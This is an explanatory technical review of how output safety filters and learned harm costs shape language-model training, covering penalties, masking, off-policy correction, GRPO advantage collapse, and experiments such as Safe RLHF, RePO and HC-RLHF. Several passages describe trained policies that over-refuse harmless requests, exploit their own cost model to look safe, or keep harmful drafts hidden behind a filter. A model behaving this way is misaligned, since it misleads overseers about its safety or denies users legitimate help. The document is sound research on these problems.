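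A's score falls from 2 to 0, as it would under a harm cost with λ = 2. The policy's share of A settles at 33%, below the reference model's 50% only because B now scores higher. A remains 2.5 times as likely as C, as in the reference model, because the learner gets the same score for both.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. A range of unsafe actions then earn the same reward, which they call "action aliasing". In a simplified drone-balancing task, they updated a policy 50 times with such a filter in place. The policy never entered the safe region, and even its corrected action would not have reached the best safe one. Moving the policy's action toward the safe region did not change the reward.

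A more helpful filter can make this worse. If it rewrites A into B and credits A with B's reward of 1, the policy proposes A 57% of the time, more often than the reference model did, because the harmful draft now earns the same reward as the safe one. The user receives B 92% of the time, so the full system works very well, but the weights are more harmful than when training started.

### Penalising blocked answers

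An informed filter with a penalty of 2 gives A a score of −2, and the policy then proposes A 6% of the time, which is the soft optimum for λ = 4. An informed filter therefore affects the weights in the same way as a soft harm penalty. It can't reduce the probability of A to zero either, even though it delivers no harmful answers while it runs.

In general, if a blocked answer had reward r, the fallback has reward f and the extra penalty is p, the filter has the same effect on that answer as a harm cost of r − f + p. This cost rises with the answer's reward. Suppose a second harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1. Under the soft constraint with λ = 4, its total is 5 − 4 = +1, which is higher than the refusal's. The informed filter gives it −2, like any other blocked answer, so being more helpful doesn't raise a harmful answer's total. But the filter treats a slightly dangerous answer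 and a catastrophic one alike, whereas a cost model can give the catastrophic one a much higher cost.

A developer could raise p while the filter blocks too many answers and lower it otherwise. This would be the Lagrangian method with a cost of 0 or 1, except that the filter removes the blocked answer's own reward.

Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty improved training on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Too large a penalty can make training worse. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game where most possible commands are invalid. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 per invalid command earned the full 40 points. With a penalty of 1, they stopped selecting invalid units but earned nothing. On the three larger maps, none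 of the penalties worked, and the agents averaged at most 1 point. On the largest map, a random choice of unit was valid only 0.3% of the time, so the agents almost never encountered anything useful to learn from.

The filter's mistakes also affect the weights. If the filter wrongly blocks B as well and gives B −2, the policy learns to refuse 65% of the time and still proposes A 22% of the time. Correcting the filter afterwards wouldn't change the policy without further training.

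A network can spread the effect further, because it uses the same internal features for many prompts. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that updates against invalid actions in one situation can suppress valid actions in situations the agent hasn't visited. By the same mechanism, penalties for "mix the bleach with" could make a model reluctant to discuss using bleach in laundry, though the result concerns agents with a fixed set of actions, not language models.

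Once an answer passes the filter, the penalty gives the model no reason to make it any safer. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) argue that training a model to avoid being filtered often moves its answers close to the classifier's cut-off, where the classifier is most likely to pass harmful answers and block safe ones. They prove that the combined system of model and filter has its lowest value at the cut-off if the value of passing an answer never rises with its harm score, the value of blocking it never falls, and the two values are equal at the cut-off.

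Their remedy adds |t − 0.5| to the reward, where t is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. An answer at 0.05 gains 0.45, and so does one at 0.95, which the filter will reliably catch. This is sensible for a system that always runs its filter, but it could be harmful if the policy is used without one, because it rewards a plainly dangerous draft more than a borderline one.

### Dropping blocked answers

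Dropping A from the loss stops the policy from learning anything about A, including that it should avoid A.

When the policy writes B or C, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to A's logit is −π(A) in both cases. The total push on A's logit from the surviving answers is therefore

$$-\pi(A)\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{survivors}}\big(s_i-b\big)$$

If b is the survivors' own mean, the deviations from it sum to zero, so the push is zero and A's logit stays where it started. A's probability still falls from 50% to 45%, because B's logit rises by as much as C's falls, which increases their combined weight. If training had started from the reward-only policy, in which B and C already have the right ratio, A would have stayed at 78%.

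The choice of baseline can change the sign of the expected push on A's logit. Suppose the code computes the mean over all answers, including A's reward of 2, before dropping A. The mean is then 1.3, both survivors are below it, and the update pushes them down. The expected push on A's logit is +0.175, so the policy moves towards the answer that the developer meant to exclude. With a baseline of zero, the push is −0.15.

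Masking avoids this dependence on the baseline. If the filter masks A and the loss uses the rescaled probabilities, A's logit no longer affects the probability of B or C, so its gradient is zero whatever the baseline. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four equally likely actions, one of which is invalid. After a valid action earns a reward of 1, the gradient on the invalid action's logit is -0.25 in ordinary training and zero in training with the mask.

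They also tested a version that samples with the mask but computes the loss without it, which amounts to dropping blocked samples. On their largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that used the mask for both sampling and the loss.

Masking can leave a poor but permitted option with a lower logit than a forbidden one. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes this effect in factory scheduling. This happens because a permitted action that turns out badly receives a negative update, while a forbidden action receives none. In the mould example, dropping A cuts the policy's refusals from 20% to 11% and leaves A at 45%.

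### Training on the replacement

The last treatment uses the safe replacement itself as training data. The danger is that the code logs the filter's refusal as if the policy had written it.

The reference model refuses 20% of the time. After the filter replaces every A with a refusal, 70% of the logged answers are refusals. They score 0 against a mean of 0.3, so the expected push on C is −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21. The policy's own refusals account for only −0.06 of this. The remaining −0.15 is the same push that A receives when the learner credits it with the refusal's reward. Here it falls on C instead, so when the policy proposes something harmful, it learns to refuse less often.

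This is an off-policy error, meaning the data come from a different distribution than the gradient formula assumes. *REX-RAG* (2025) derives the general form for a model whose reasoning contains passages from a second policy. Treating those passages as the model's own gives them too much weight. If they score below average, their probability can fall so fast that the model almost stops producing them.

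The usual correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight,

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

where μ is the distribution that actually produced the logged answers. For the refusal, w is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which removes the excess. But no weight can restore the missing push on A, because A never appears in the log. With the weighted mean as the baseline, the corrected update is the same as if A had simply been dropped.

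For long answers, importance weights can become very large or very small. According to Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, developers respond by clipping the weights, deleting tokens with extreme weights, or discarding whole answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reused each batch of answers for 32 updates in a test on school mathematics problems. With clipped weights, accuracy was about 53%, matching training on fresh answers. Ignoring the mismatch or leaving the weights unclipped lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

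The correction doesn't always matter much. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) removed it from four related algorithms and found that training remained stable. In one of them, the final reward was 0.71 without the correction and 0.74 with it. However, both experiments used answers from a slightly older copy of the same model. A filter may insert a stock refusal that the policy would hardly ever write, which makes the mismatch far larger.

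*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds a stronger model's answers to the policy's own samples, which creates a gap closer to this one. It divides the policy's probability for each token by the stronger model's, and the resulting weights tend to be small. A fixed refusal is an extreme case because the filter, once it intervenes, writes every token with probability 1. A refusal the policy was unlikely to produce therefore gets a tiny weight and barely changes the policy.

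Ritter and colleagues avoid importance weights. They fit the policy's log-probabilities directly to target values, using the distribution that produced the data as the reference for the drift penalty. They developed this method for outdated samples, not for filters. In the mould example, if the reference model and its refusing filter produced the data, the targets would be 0% for A, 54% for B and 46% for C. But calculating these targets requires the total probability that the user receives a refusal, including the probability of every harmful draft that the filter would have blocked. For real text, a developer could only estimate this total.

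A simpler rule is to leave inserted text out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends this for search results and other tool output, and suggests an automatic check that the loss covers only tokens the policy produced. A developer who applies the rule to a filter must still decide what to do with the blocked draft.

Plain imitation gives a very different result. If the developer fine-tunes the policy to copy whatever the user received, regardless of reward, the policy moves towards the filter's output and A's probability approaches zero. Starting from the reward-only policy, copying a refusing filter produces a model that refuses 83% of the time. Copying a resampling filter produces a model that outputs B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, which is the hard optimum. Imitation therefore trains the filter's behaviour, including its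 over-refusals, into the weights.

### When the filter blocks every sample

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each answer's advantage, the quantity that multiplies its gradient, is

$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\text{mean}(s)}{\text{standard deviation}(s)}$$

If the filter blocks every answer in the group and gives each a score of −2, the mean is also −2 and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the code sets the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. Raising the penalty to 200 would not change this. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that ordinary training curves don't reveal this failure. *ExTra* (2026) adds that if the drift penalty is a separate term in the loss, only that term still affects the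 update, which then pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

This happens most on the prompts where the policy is most harmful. If the policy answers a prompt harmfully 78% of the time, all eight answers in a group are harmful 14% of the time. At 99%, the share rises to 92%. Crediting blocked answers with the refusal's reward adds to the problem, because a group that mixes harmful answers and refusals then also has equal scores.

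When every answer in a group is harmful, a learned harm cost can still favour the least harmful one, because it usually gives different answers different scores. But if all the costs are equal, they cancel, and only the differences in helpfulness remain. The update then teaches the policy to prefer the most helpful of the harmful answers, whereas an informed filter would have taught it nothing. In groups that mix harmful and harmless answers, dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel much of the effect of a larger penalty or multiplier.

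Developers often remove such groups. For its safety training, the Qwen Team generated eight answers per prompt and kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. This makes training more efficient, but it also discards the prompts that the starting model answered harmfully all eight times. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several alternatives, including DAPO, which resamples groups with equal scores, and RL-ZVP, which builds a training signal from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Resampling only helps if the policy sometimes writes a safe answer. If the policy answers a prompt harmfully 99% of the time, 64 samples will include a safe answer only 47% of the time.

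### The optimality theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter in the loop need not limit how good a policy can become, though engineers have often assumed that it does. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which, like an ideal shield, corrects every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. It also assumes that every training run begins in a state from which the system can stay safe, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes during training.

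Under these conditions, no training run ever violates the safety limit, and any algorithm that converges in an ordinary environment of this kind also converges in the filtered one, provided its usual technical conditions still hold. The third and most important conclusion is that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any perfectly safe policy could achieve.

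The proof is that the filter always outputs a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions.

But this argument concerns only the action after filtering. Suppose the best safe answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal. A policy that refuses every time earns the same reward as one that writes the instructions every time and has the filter replace them with the same refusal. Both are therefore optimal under the theorem, though the second has a violation rate of 100% with the filter off.

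A penalty for blocked proposals separates these two policies. Without a drift penalty, a policy that makes only the best safe proposals incurs no penalty, so the best achievable score stays the same. Any policy within ε of that score can then lose at most ε to penalties. For single answers with a penalty of p per blocked answer, the filter therefore blocks at most a fraction ε/p of them. With a penalty of 2, a policy within 0.01 of the best achievable score would propose a harmful answer at most 0.5% of the time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same argument informally, but warn that a policy trained in practice is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

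RLHF breaks one of the theorem's conditions even if the filter is perfect. The theorem requires a reward that depends only on the action after filtering, but the drift penalty usually applies to the text the policy wrote before filtering. In the mould example, the user therefore gets B only 54% of the time when A is credited with the refusal's reward, compared with 80% under the best safe policy. Without the drift penalty, the policy would learn to propose B every time.

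Oh and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. A filter that simulated each action's consequences before allowing it had no violations in five runs of each task. A filter that needed less computation, because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than a method that limits average harm. Returns with both filters were at least as high as with that method. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The network used by the filters had already trained for 2 million steps.

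A guard model for text is closer to an approximate filter than to a perfect one, because it is a learned estimate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to a humanoid robot that trains behind a learned filter and receives no safety penalty. When the robot had to walk while avoiding a protected area, it was safe 99.95% of the time with the filter and kept 97% of the return it earned without one. But they state that the theorem guarantees nothing for the robot they deployed, because its filter only approximates a perfect one.

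## Experiments that train language models against a learned harm cost

With perfect optimisation, a harm cost makes harmful answers rarer by a predictable amount. In practice, developers have to learn the cost from human labels, estimate the average harm from samples, and adjust a network with billions of parameters. Five studies from 2023 to 2026 trained language models under such harm constraints. All of them measured the trained policy's violation rate without an output filter. Their models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

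### Turning labels into a cost

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, is the origin of this line of work. Its cost model C trains on both the raters' safety labels and their harm rankings, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ the less harmful one, s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term is the ranking loss that reward models use. It depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost wouldn't change it. The other two terms fix the zero point, because they push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. A cost of −2 then means an 88% chance that a rater would mark the answer as harmless.

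In the third and final round of training, the cost model correctly identified the more harmful answer in 74% of test pairs, and the sign of its cost gave the right label for 86% of answers. Label accuracy had been 96% in the first round and fell to 85% in the second, when the researchers began adding prompts written to provoke harmful answers. When Dai and colleagues instead used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less.

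Rankings and labels can push an answer's learned cost in opposite directions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that k answers to one prompt yield k labels but k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the rankings outweigh the labels as k grows. In its worked example, a prompt has about five answers, and every comparison ranks one safe answer as more harmful than an even safer one. The cost model ends up giving that safe answer a cost of +0.1, on the harmful side of zero. This is a worst case, because in real data many comparisons would pair the safe answer with a harmful one, which lowers its cost.

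### Updating λ during training

Having relaxed their per-answer constraint to an average one, Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. The rule for the multiplier is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k - \tau)$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of the cost of recent answers, τ is the limit and α is a step size. Using the logarithm keeps λ above zero. With α at 0.04, the value in the later rounds, and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 8% in one step. A multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.8%, so once λ has fallen low it is slow to rise again.

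The policy update divides the whole score by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ doesn't produce very large updates. This gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 each gets half, and at λ = 4 the cost gets 80%. The algorithm applies half of the drift penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division the penalty has a weight of β/2 for any value of λ.

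This differs slightly from the soft optimum, where a larger λ also weakens the drift penalty relative to the score. Here, even an infinite λ would leave harmful answers with some probability. But with the study's β of 0.1, each point of cost would then divide an answer's weight by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an open model that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled three to six answers per prompt from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the model (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the prompt set.

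After three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges compared answers from the first and last models side by side and rated the last model 238 Elo points higher on harmlessness and 364 higher on helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 268 and 245 points.

The crowdworkers whose labels had trained the cost model also judged which answers were harmful in the final evaluation. The evaluation prompts were new to the model, but they resembled the training data because they included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each round. A policy could do well in this evaluation and still fail on other kinds of attack.

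The fall to 2.45% also reflects much more than the multiplier. Every round brought new prompts, labels and scorers. The limit on average cost dropped from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two. Each round's finished policy became the next round's reference model, so the drift penalty stopped pulling the policy back towards Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues didn't run three rounds on the same data with a fixed weight, which would have shown how much the multiplier contributed.

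The Safe RLHF paper tested the separate labelling of help and harm. Raters agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of harm judgements, but on only 62% when they gave one overall preference. A policy trained on those overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

The study doesn't measure over-refusal. Its helpfulness comparisons would penalise a model that refused everything, but they don't show how often the model refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Dai and colleagues also write that a deployed system should have checks before and after generation, so they thought the soft constraint needed a filter alongside it.

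### Does the weight need to adapt?

To test Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on the harm cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

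This is a little surprising, since an adaptive multiplier eventually settles, and in theory a fixed weight at that value has the same best policy. Perhaps the best weight lay between the ones tested, or perhaps changing the weight during training leads to a better policy. The paper's formula for the fixed weights also lacks the division by 1 + λ. If the code lacked it too, a weight of 100 would have made the drift penalty almost irrelevant, and the comparison would have changed the relative strength of that penalty as well as whether the weight adapts.

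*Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes the opposite position and fixes the weight. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\theta),\,0\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the mean reward and $J_C$ is the mean cost minus the limit. While the mean cost is within the limit, training only raises the reward. When the mean cost exceeds the limit, the cost enters the update at full weight, with no gradual build-up.

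The paper proves that if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose the best policy exceeded the limit by more than ε. Its penalty would then be larger than R_max, so its total score would be negative. A policy that meets the limit has no penalty, so if its reward is at least zero, it would score higher, which is a contradiction. If its reward could be as low as −R_max, the same argument would need twice the penalty.

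The bound is also loose at the weight of 20 used in the experiments. If rewards reached 10, that weight would guarantee only that the mean cost is at most 0.5 above the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* says that its objective enforces safety on average, not for each sample, because a worst-case limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

In a test of different weights, a fixed weight of 30 brought every answer within the safe range, but many had low rewards. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in the unsafe range. The cost model used in training also scored both runs, so the perfect result at 30 shows only that the policy learned to produce answers which that model rates as safe.

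The method also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model, which its designers found marks many harmless answers as unsafe. They trained a classifier instead, using 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination of cost model and objective and tested all four on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier not used in the training, judged the answers.

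| Cost model | Objective | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 14. Changing both raised it by 34.5 points, 10 more than the sum of the separate gains. The objective therefore mattered more with the better cost model. People and WildGuard agreed, so the gain is unlikely to come just from a policy exploiting its own cost model. But the comparison includes only one policy per combination, and other settings for the adaptive multiplier might have narrowed the gap.

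These results also conflict with the finding by Dai and colleagues that a plain classifier makes a poor cost model. The new classifier started from a chat model that already had safety training, and its training examples focused on jailbreaks and on harmless answers containing alarming words. Those differences may matter more than whether the loss includes rankings.

The new policy's advantage over other soft methods is much smaller. In human comparisons of harmlessness on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 59% against Safe RLHF and only 52% against SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

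### Counting only the harmful answers

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, stops very harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones by setting negative costs to zero before taking the average:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c,0)\big]$$

This method sets each negative cost to zero and then averages, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages first and then sets a negative result to zero. For two answers with costs of −10 and +5, the penalised quantity is 2.5 under this method and zero under *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

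Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to the original per-answer constraint. Costs are never negative, so if any answer the policy might give has a positive cost, the average cost is positive, and letting λ grow without limit makes the objective infinite. A policy that minimizes the objective must therefore never give a harmful answer, and for such policies the last term is zero.

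The equivalence requires an unlimited λ, but Peng and colleagues cap λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another to keep training under control. Once λ reaches the cap, the method applies a fixed penalty to the harmful part of the cost. A standard language model gives every answer some probability, so a large enough sample would always contain some harmful answers. Since λ can only rise, it would eventually reach any cap.

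In each training batch, the algorithm trains answers with costs at or below zero for helpfulness alone. It trains answers with costs above zero on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), as in Safe RLHF. A refusal therefore earns no extra credit for being more harmless than a safe, useful answer. In theory, such credit is one of the ways a soft constraint could lead to over-refusal.

Peng and colleagues first checked whether offsetting happens in real training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although the cost model rated nearly half of its answers harmful. They then trained it five times with Safe RLHF and five times with RePO. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still harmful with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

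The table compares the finished models by the share of answers that the training cost model scored above zero and the share that GPT-4o did not rate as safe. The last column gives the change in average score from the reward model.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful, by training cost model | Not safe, by GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 56.0% | 76.3% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
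| | SACPO | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 58.4% | 78.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the fewest harmful answers on both models, according to both judges. On Llama, Safe RLHF brought the mean cost down to −6.92, far below the limit of zero, but 23% of answers were still above the limit. Their costs were offset in the mean by the low costs of other answers.

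GPT-4o and the cost model give very different estimates of how much harm remains, partly because they scored answers to different prompts. GPT-4o mostly scored answers to separate sets of malicious, hateful and physically dangerous requests, while the cost model scored answers to prompts from the dataset that had also supplied the training prompts. But the two also rank the methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF ranks ahead of SACPO under the cost model and behind it under GPT-4o. Safe RLHF was trained against the same cost model, so its policy may have learned to lower the predicted cost in ways that don't improve its GPT-4o scores.

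The comparison isn't perfectly matched either. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used the released model from the first round of Safe RLHF instead of training their own. For Llama, they ran both methods themselves, but the policy's learning rate was 2.5 times as high for RePO. Some of RePO's lead could come from the higher rate, although RePO also led in the five paired runs on Alpaca-7B.

### Testing the average before release

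All of these methods estimate the mean cost from a limited number of answers, and the true mean could be higher than the estimate. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by adding a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. Afterwards it scores the trained model's answers to those prompts and returns the model only if

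$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; \tau$$

where $\bar c$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of m costs, and t is the usual value from Student's t-distribution for confidence 1 − δ. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.10. A model with a measured mean of −0.2 would pass a limit of zero, but one with a mean of −0.1 would narrowly fail.

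The method therefore applies a hard pass-or-fail test to the whole model, whereas an output filter judges each answer separately. If the sample mean is normally distributed and users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, the probability of releasing a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

To make passing the final test more likely, training requires the mean cost plus K standard deviations to stay within the limit, with a larger K than the final test requires. This partly discourages offsetting high costs with low ones. A policy with half its costs at −10 and half at +5 breaks the training constraint if K is above 1/3. It would still pass the final test easily, because that test's margin shrinks as the number of answers grows.

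Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a failure rate of 10%. No run returned a model that violated the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of producing no violations in 30 runs, so the result supports the theorem. But every trained model passed the test, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting a model that violated the limit.

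In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.2-3B once at each of five limits between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF adds a margin, so its effective limit is lower than the stated one. A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit.

Both experiments used the same cost model to train the language model and to judge whether it was safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained that cost model on rankings alone, without the terms that fix the zero point. The ranking loss stays the same if every cost shifts by a constant, so no human label ties a cost of zero to the border between harmless and harmful. A guarantee from the test that the mean cost is below zero therefore doesn't establish anything definite about harm.

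In a second evaluation, on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

### A multiplier for every training example

A single λ puts the same training pressure on prompts the model already handles safely as on those it keeps getting wrong. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own multiplier, which rises while that example violates its constraint and falls once it no longer does. They also add a quadratic penalty, which penalizes large violations more than proportionally and has better theoretical guarantees for neural networks than the plain Lagrangian method.

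Their study is only indirect evidence about Safe RLHF, because it uses supervised fine-tuning and has no learned harm cost. It constrains the probability of a refusal instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \begin{cases}\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\ge\varepsilon_U & \text{for each harmful prompt}\\[2pt] \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\le\varepsilon_H & \text{for each harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

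The reference model here is a helpful but unsafe version of Llama-7B, so staying close to it on ordinary requests preserves helpfulness. The second constraint directly limits over-refusal, and none of the other four methods does this.

With per-example constraints, the model refused 100% of harmful test prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answers to ordinary instructions, fell by 5%. Average constraints and the baseline methods reduced the win rate by 9% at the same refusal rate. Hounie and colleagues counted refusals by matching key phrases. This method is independent of the training, but it could count an answer as a refusal if the answer opens with an apology and then gives the harmful advice.

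They therefore also scored answers to a different set of prompts with one of the Safe RLHF cost models, which was not used to train their model. The table shows selected runs, with drift measured as KL divergence on ordinary instructions.

| Constraint | Drift from the helpful model | Answers scored harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average, first setting | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average, second setting | 5 | 78% |
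| Per example | 0.2 | 96% |
| Per example, relaxed | 0.12 | 77% |

The relaxed version lets an example exceed its limit with a penalty, which reduces drift further but allows more harm. Results varied much more between runs for the average constraint (78%, with a spread of 30 points) than for the per-example constraint (96%, with a spread of 2 points).

The methods differ mainly in the worst cases. In the 5% of test examples where the constraint measure was largest, it averaged 0.09 with per-example constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a separate task, where a model ranks search results, Hounie and colleagues tried to close this gap by tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty. Both changes reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged. A developer who only raises λ may therefore make safe answers safer without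 improving answers to the worst prompts.

The multipliers exist only for training examples, so the method works on new prompts only if the network generalises, as it did on these test sets. The harmless prompts were mostly ordinary instructions, and a model could do well on them and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which prompts the model should refuse. In the mould example, labelling the question "harmful" would train the model to refuse it, even though a safe answer exists.

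## Experiments on multipliers that fail to enforce the limit

A self-adjusting multiplier λ keeps harm within a limit only if λ responds to the policy's real rate of harm and the policy responds to λ. In 2026, researchers found that either response can fail in ordinary training code. In the worst cases, λ rises throughout training while the model stays about as harmful as it would be without a limit. Most of the evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt with each other.

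### Scoring each answer against its group

Safe RLHF uses an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected score for each prompt. That network is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO to avoid training it. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of answers (64 in that paper's experiments). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

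Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps the updates about the same size whatever the rewards' scale. It also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers score alike, because their standard deviation is small. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this weighting as a bias and removes the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO.

### How the division cancels the multiplier

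Suppose a scorer estimates the probability p that an answer gives real help with a harmful request. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, rewards such an answer with 1 − p and subtracts a further λp to enforce the harm limit, so the total is 1 − (1 + λ)p. An answer's distance from the group mean then grows in proportion to 1 + λ. So does the standard deviation, and the factor cancels:

$$A_i=-\frac{(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

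The table works this out for four invented answers to one harmful prompt. Their mean p is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Harm probability p | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 4 | GRPO advantage, any λ | Unscaled advantage, λ = 0 | Unscaled advantage, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −1.67 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.33 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.33 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
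| 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.00 | +0.3 | +1.5 |

The GRPO column would be the same even with λ at 400. Without the division by the standard deviation, a multiplier of 4 makes every push on this prompt five times as strong, so avoiding harm carries more weight relative to the drift penalty and to what the policy learns from harmless prompts.

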